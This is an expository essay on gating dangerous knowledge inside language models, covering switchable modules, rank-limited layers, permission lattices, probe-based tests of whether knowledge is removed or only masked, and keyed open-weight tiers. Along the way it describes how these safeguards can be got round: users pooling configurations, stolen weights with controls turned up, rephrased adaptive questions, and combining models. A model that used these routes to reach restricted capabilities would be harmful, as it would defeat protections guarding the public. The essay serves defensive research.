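When an organization keeps Secret and Top Secret files on physically separate networks, someone can still carry a disk from one to the other, but a wrong software setting can't connect them. With GRAM, only the value of m keeps the stranger from using the virology module. A server that handles several users' requests together has to apply the right value to each, and a bug or a stolen administrator's account could switch the module on for the wrong person. Engineers can thoroughly check the code that sets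 m, but the separation still depends on software running on a shared machine.

Training also leaks restricted information into the core. In Bell-LaPadula's terms, the virology module may use the core because that is reading down, but training the core on virology papers is writing down, which Bell-LaPadula forbids. Anthropic's summary describes the core's general weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text, but in the main experiment they were frozen for only half of the restricted batches.

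The developer can choose this share. In the story experiment, when the core never learned from restricted batches, forbidden topics scored 0.69 and general stories scored 0.90. When it always did, general stories rose to 0.97, but forbidden topics rose to 0.89 and permitted ones to 1.04. Restricted text improves the core, so the developer has to decide how much of that improvement to give up to keep scores on forbidden topics low.

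A stricter version would satisfy noninterference. The core would never learn from restricted text, and no module would be active while the core learned from general text. The shared weights would then be the same as if the restricted text had not existed. The published tests changed only one of these settings at a time, so they don't measure how much performance this version would lose. When only the random modules were removed in the story experiment, the general score fell from 0.98 with all modules off to 0.87 with one on.

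Using a separate network for each access level duplicates everything the levels have in common. The Air Force had the same problem when it bought a computer for each security level. GRAM instead uses one shared model of 800 million weights and adds four modules totaling about 200 million. Each module can be on or off, which allows sixteen configurations. How a developer should combine several restrictions in one set of weights is a separate problem.

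A developer could also combine the two approaches. It could train one model, delete the modules from the public copy, and keep the full model on separate, better guarded machines for approved users. A wrong setting on the public machines then couldn't expose the virology module, because it wouldn't be there, and a thief who copied the weights on those machines would get only the core. With two or three groups of users, this would cost little more than running one model. With sixteen groups, most of the machines would sit idle much of the time, and the developer might have to switch modules in software for all but the most dangerous fields.

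Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that building it into a real training system would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

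## One set of weights with a lattice of permissions

A developer has to build GRAM's modules into a model during its original training, and each module is either on or off. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) describes controls that a developer can add to a finished model and turn down by degrees. It applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires, to the computation inside the network. In a least-privilege language model, the operator chooses how much of that computation the model may use for each request.

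### Narrowing a layer

A layer multiplies incoming activity by large matrices of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix W with a sum of numbered terms, and at level n the layer uses only the first n of them:

W(n) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ.

Each a is a row that measures something in the input, and each b is a column that writes the result into the output. The number of terms limits the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary.

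For example, a layer could have two terms, with a₁ = (1, 1), a₂ = (1, −1), b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). For the input (3, 1), the dot products with a₁ and a₂ are 4 and 2, so the full output is (4, 2). Level 1 uses only the first term, so the output is (4, 0). The second number is 0 for every input at this level, and later layers never receive the second term's output. Each level keeps all the terms of the levels below it, so raising the level restores exactly what lowering it removed.

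Cutting terms from an ordinary model ruins its writing because it was not trained to work without them. Rauba and colleagues therefore retrained the model, using both the full matrices and one randomly chosen lower level at every step. The retrained models predicted text almost as well at most levels as at the highest.

In this design, a monitor gathers signals about a request, an allocator picks the level, and an enforcer applies it inside the network. In one test, Pythia-1B, a small research model, had to determine whether a string of letters contained a shorter string. It was right almost every time with all 2,048 terms and 76 percent of the time with 128. With an allocator that started at 128 terms and added more whenever the model was uncertain, it was right 89 percent of the time and used an average of 291 terms.

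That rule works poorly for dangerous knowledge, because a hard virology question would get a higher level no matter who asked it. The allocator in these tests also received only the prompt, but in access control the level has to depend on the user's account.

It also has to affect some subjects more than others. Rauba and colleagues found that lowering the level in a few chosen layers of a model with half a billion weights reduced its accuracy in chemistry alone, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on the other subjects they tested.

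### A configuration for each user

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, turn these controls into a system of permissions, which they call capability-gated deployment. (Vanagas also worked on the earlier paper.) A configuration sets a level for each control. The developer searches for a configuration that suppresses the subjects a user isn't permitted to access and preserves the rest. When a request arrives, the server looks up the account, applies its configuration and shows the user only the output.

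One configuration dominates another if none of its controls is set lower than in the other. The configurations form a lattice, as security labels do. The meet of two configurations takes the lower setting of each control, and the join takes the higher.

Suppose a model has two controls, each with levels 0, 1 and 2, for nine possible configurations. Setting the first control to 0 suppresses biology, and setting the second to 1 suppresses chemistry.

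| Configuration | Control 1 | Control 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No biology | 0 | 2 |
| No chemistry | 2 | 1 |
| Meet of the two | 0 | 1 |
| Join of the two | 2 | 2 |

A stranger who is allowed neither subject gets the meet, (0, 1). If a user with the no-biology configuration and a user with the no-chemistry configuration share their answers, together they have access to both subjects. The join of their configurations is (2, 2), the unrestricted model, just as the join of Ana's and Ben's clearances is Chloe's.

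Pooling is more troubling when the developer has denied both users the same subject. If (0, 2) and (2, 0) both suppress biology, their join is again the unrestricted model. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require that if no member of a group that might collude may have a subject, the group's join must also suppress that subject. A developer could meet this requirement by using the same biology setting for everyone it denies biology. For example, the join of (0, 2) and (0, 1) is (0, 2), which still suppresses biology.

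The theorem about pooling proves only that a group can do at least as well as its best member on any subject, because the others can pass their questions to that member. It doesn't prove that two users can do everything the join can, since the server never runs the join for either of them. It also sets no upper limit on what people can do by combining answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that two models used together produced vulnerable code in 43 percent of attempts, while neither exceeded 3 percent alone.

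### Separation, gates and filters

Vanagas and colleagues define two kinds of separation between a user and a forbidden subject. Let α be the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 25 percent for questions with four choices. A configuration c has behavioural separation with tolerance ε if

accuracy of the model's answers under c ≤ α + ε.

The second kind concerns the network's internal activity. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to that activity, that tries to predict the right answer. A configuration has representational separation with tolerance δ if

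accuracy of the best probe under c ≤ α + δ,

where "best" means best within a class of probes chosen beforehand. If that class includes the model's own final step, which turns activity into an answer, representational separation implies behavioural separation. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one.

The masking gap, which is the smallest possible δ minus the smallest possible ε, distinguishes a gate from a filter. Suppose a restriction lowers a model's accuracy from 65 to 27 percent. If a probe still reaches 60 percent accuracy, the smallest δ is 35 points and the smallest ε is 2. The gap is then 33 points, so the restriction mostly hides the knowledge. If the probe reaches only 29 percent, the gap is 2 points and the restriction is close to a pure gate.

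### Adding a second restriction

A developer would like to find one configuration that suppresses biology and another that suppresses chemistry, then take their meet for users who should have neither. Vanagas and colleagues prove that biology stays suppressed at the meet if lowering controls never makes the model more accurate on biology. They call this assumption monotone elicitation. The proof takes one step. The meet is below both configurations, so

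accuracy(meet) ≤ the lower of the two accuracies.

The assumption does not always hold. A lower setting leaves the layer fewer directions to write in, but it can raise accuracy by removing a term that was pushing the model towards a wrong answer. When Vanagas and colleagues changed one control at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. The theorem requires the assumption only where a meet is compared with the two configurations that form it, and small violations weaken its result only slightly. For example, if accuracy at the meet can exceed the lower of the two configurations' accuracies by at most 2 points, separation weakens by at most 2 points.

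No similar result exists for the subjects the user is supposed to keep. Suppose the model prefers the right answer to every history question by a margin of 10, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 4, so every answer is still right, but both together leave a margin of −2, so every answer is wrong. This happens even though their effects on the margin simply add up. Any formula that predicts the worst combined loss of accuracy from the two separate losses is therefore useless, because it has to allow for a total loss even when both separate losses are zero.

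### Tests on two small models

Vanagas and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B, two open models with 1.7 billion weights each. Qwen3 has 28 blocks with three controllable matrices each, or 84 controls in total. With ten levels per control, there are 10⁸⁴ configurations, too many for any search to try, so the program measured controls one at a time, made a shortlist and built combinations from it.

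The forbidden subjects came from the WMDP benchmark, which has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The model was supposed to keep its accuracy in related subjects, such as college biology and computer science, and in unrelated ones, such as philosophy and law. It also had to stay fluent, which meant that its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations it is choosing among, could rise by at most 10 percent.

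Before measuring anything, the researchers divided each set of questions in two. They used one half for the search and read the results on the other half only once, at the end. The table shows the three configurations selected for Qwen3, with accuracy figures in percentage points.

| Target subject | Original accuracy above chance, held-out half | Drop on the search half | Drop on the held-out half | Loss in related subjects, held-out half | Perplexity relative to the full model |
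|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40.1 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry | 22.8 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.10 |
| Cybersecurity | 16.6 | 3.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Suppression on the held-out half was about half as large as on the search half for biology and a third as large for chemistry. For cybersecurity there was no suppression, and accuracy rose slightly. On the search half, all three restrictions had also seemed to improve performance on the related subjects. A search that tries thousands of settings will find some that happen to work well on the questions it used, which is why the held-out half matters.

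The restrictions also lost nearly all their selectivity. On the held-out half, biology accuracy fell by 3.8 points under the biology restriction, 3.9 under the chemistry restriction and 3.8 under the cybersecurity restriction.

Every cybersecurity configuration exceeded the fluency limit, and the table shows the one that exceeded it by the least. This is partly because Qwen3 knew less about cybersecurity to begin with. In a later comparison limited to questions the unrestricted model got right, single controls affected cybersecurity about as much as biology, and chemistry was unusually easy to suppress. Relevant knowledge may also lie outside the 84 matrices, or be spread over too many of them. If it overlaps with ordinary programming, as seems likely from the way GRAM divides code from security papers, better controls may not help much. Vanagas and colleagues did not test programming separately.

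SmolLM2 gave similar results. Biology suppression fell from 10.1 points on the search half to 6.1 on the held-out half, and cybersecurity suppression fell from 7.9 to 2.5. The chemistry restriction lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the search half but raised it by 4.1 on the held-out half.

### Combined restrictions in practice

Combining restrictions mostly strengthened suppression. For Qwen3, the researchers combined 13 restrictions into 54 pairs and 24 triples, then checked whether each restriction still suppressed its own subject as well as it had alone. Suppression was weaker in 102 of 180 comparisons on the search half but in only 35 on the held-out half. None of those 35 declines was larger than 2.4 points or statistically significant. So the theorem's assumption is false in general but held approximately where the theorem uses it.

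Usefulness was less predictable. In SmolLM2, no single restriction changed accuracy in the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but applying all three lowered it by 17.1 points. This result is similar to the history example, but with real questions.

The meet of Qwen3's biology and chemistry restrictions also made the model less fluent, raising perplexity by 18 percent, although each restriction alone had stayed within the limit. No meet of separately chosen restrictions stayed within the limit in 24 runs on Qwen3 or 4 on SmolLM2. Searching for both restrictions together did find acceptable configurations. But if every combination needs its own search, ten subjects could require 1,023 searches, and the lattice no longer saves the developer that work. Searching still takes much less compute than training a model for each combination. The whole procedure for one model took about 45 hours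 of processor time, including 23 hours of retraining that is done only once.

### How much knowledge the gates removed

Vanagas and colleagues conclude that their restrictions remove knowledge instead of masking it. They fitted a probe to Qwen3's last layer and measured the masking gap, which is how much more the model's accuracy fell than the probe's. For comparison, they built a pure filter by shuffling the unrestricted model's four answer letters after the network had finished, which made the answers wrong but left the knowledge intact. On held-out questions, the restrictions' masking gap was 13 percent of the filter's for biology, 7 percent for chemistry and −5 percent for cybersecurity.

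Yet probes at every depth showed that knowledge of the forbidden subjects passed through all the gates and was still readable at the last layer. The two findings are compatible because the restrictions removed so little. Without the biology restriction, the model beat guessing by 40.1 points. The restriction took away 3.8 of those points, leaving the model about 61 percent accurate. The probe could read the remaining knowledge, and anyone could get it by asking the model. "Removal" describes only the small part that disappeared, where the model's answers and the probe's readings got worse by similar amounts.

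A small masking gap is also weak evidence when suppression is small, because a restriction that did nothing would have no gap. Under the formal definition, biology would count as separated on the held-out half only with a tolerance of about 36 points, which no developer would accept.

The probe was not very good either. With nothing restricted, it got 34.3 percent of the chemistry questions right, while the model itself got 47.8 percent. Because the probe misses much of the knowledge even when all of it is there, a low score can't show that the knowledge is gone.

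Rauba and colleagues have better evidence that deep cuts remove an ability. They trained Pythia-1B to judge whether brackets were balanced, then told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. With 512 or more terms per matrix, a probe could still read the right answer from the activity of a model that refused to give it, but with 64 or fewer, the probe did little better than chance. The task was simple, though, and the cut applied to all the modified layers at once, so the result doesn't show that a developer can remove a model's knowledge of virology while keeping its knowledge of medicine.

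Vanagas and colleagues also hoped that outsiders could detect masking by comparing answers, without looking inside the network. They predicted that a restriction that only masked knowledge would lose some of its effect when combined with others. On the search half, the correlation between the masking gap and the lost suppression was 0.88. They registered the prediction before seeing results from the held-out half, where the correlation was −0.39 across 13 restrictions, which is indistinguishable from zero. They reported that the detector had failed.

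### McCullough's finding about connected systems

Computer scientists knew long before language models that combining secure parts may not produce a secure whole. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that two systems can each satisfy a noninterference condition but violate it once they are connected.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example using nondeducibility. Systems A and B each send and receive secret messages. At some point each receives or sends a public signal to stop, then announces whether it has handled an odd or even number of secret messages. Either system may send secret messages of its own at any time before that, so the public can learn nothing from "odd" alone about what anyone sent in.

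When A and B are connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other and A's stop signal also stops B, both systems count every message that passes between them. They must therefore make the same announcement if no secret message comes from outside. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the public learns that somebody outside sent a secret message, although neither system leaks this alone.

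McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness. A secret input may not change any part of a system's state that affects its later public behaviour, so a secret input followed by a public one must have the same public effect as the public input alone. Systems that satisfy this condition still satisfy it when connected. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same. Noninterference can fail when the connected systems behave partly at random or depend on timing, but Zakinthinos and Lee proved that it still holds if no information flows back in a loop. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that the problem still arises in practice, because the condition enforced by several programming tools fails when two systems run side by side.

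Taking the meet of two configurations is easier than McCullough's case because it applies two restrictions to one network, with no messages passing between them. That may be part of why suppression held up. Vanagas and colleagues did not test a closer parallel, in which a public assistant sends part of a task to a less restricted model and reads the reply, creating the kind of loop that causes trouble.

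McCullough's remedy does suggest a way to deal with lost usefulness. Restrictiveness works by checking more than the visible output. Similarly, a developer could record how much each restriction narrows the margin on each question, as well as whether the answer is still right. In the history example, a developer who saw margins fall from 10 to 4 would have had reason not to apply both restrictions. In Qwen3 the effects on margins added up only roughly, so these records could indicate a risk but not bound the combined effect.

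### If someone has the weights

All these results assume that users can only send questions and read answers. Someone with a copy of the weights could set every control to its highest level, so the method gives no protection after a theft or an open release.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, designed tiered language models for that situation. These models also use one set of weights, but a secret key specifies how to swap about 5 percent of them between layers. The model runs as an ordinary public model unless someone applies the key, which rearranges the network and gives it extra abilities. The rearranged network learns these abilities in a separate round of training that leaves the public version almost unchanged.

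In one test, the rearranged model memorized 400 invented biographies perfectly, while the public version recalled none. An attacker who retrained the public version on half the biographies learned nothing about the other half. The key was also nearly useless to an attacker who had 90 percent of it or less.

El Feghali and colleagues achieved much stronger separation than Vanagas and colleagues, but they added the private knowledge deliberately, after the general training. Like the company adapters, their method doesn't restrict what a model has already learned from public text. It also arranges permissions in a chain, where each tier includes everything below it, so a virologist and a network defender could not each have a speciality that the other lacks. And if a key leaks, the developer can't revoke it, because copies already downloaded will keep responding to it.

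El Feghali and colleagues used models with at most 650 million weights and offered no cryptographic proof. After the private training, a simple test could partly identify which weights the key moves, but not how it rearranges them.

### Average scores and security guarantees

Even much stronger suppression would not amount to a guarantee, because Vanagas and colleagues define separation by average accuracy on a chosen set of questions. With a tolerance of five points, a model could know the answers to 6 questions out of 100, guess the rest, and score about 29.5 percent, which counts as separated. It would still count as separated if one of those six answers were the missing step in a dangerous procedure, whereas noninterference allows no such exceptions.

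An attacker can also choose the questions, rephrase them, supply hints, ask for an explanation and try again, whereas the tests used fixed multiple-choice questions. Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to the questions and probes they declared, and leave adaptive attackers and worst-case guarantees as open problems.

A theorem about a related problem suggests that the strongest form of guarantee may be impossible. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) considers people who send a service a processed version of their data, such as features of a photograph, and want it to be useful for one task and reveal nothing else. The paper assumes that the best possible reader, rather than a simple probe, examines the processed data. If that data improves predictions for the intended task by more than γ bits, it also leaks more than γ bits about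 at least one other attribute, beyond what the task's result itself reveals. The proof assumes that the data never makes the right result completely certain.

The theorem concerns users' data, not a model's knowledge, and the attribute that leaks may be harmless, so it doesn't rule out hiding virology in particular. But it is a good reason to distrust any claim that a network's internal activity contains only what a permitted task needs, when the only evidence is that one linear probe found little.

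The models' small size is another reason for doubt. Without restrictions, Qwen3 answered only about 42 percent of the held-out cybersecurity questions correctly, so there was little ability to remove. A much larger model has more knowledge, and a search that measures controls one at a time could easily miss backup routes like those Hochman and colleagues found.
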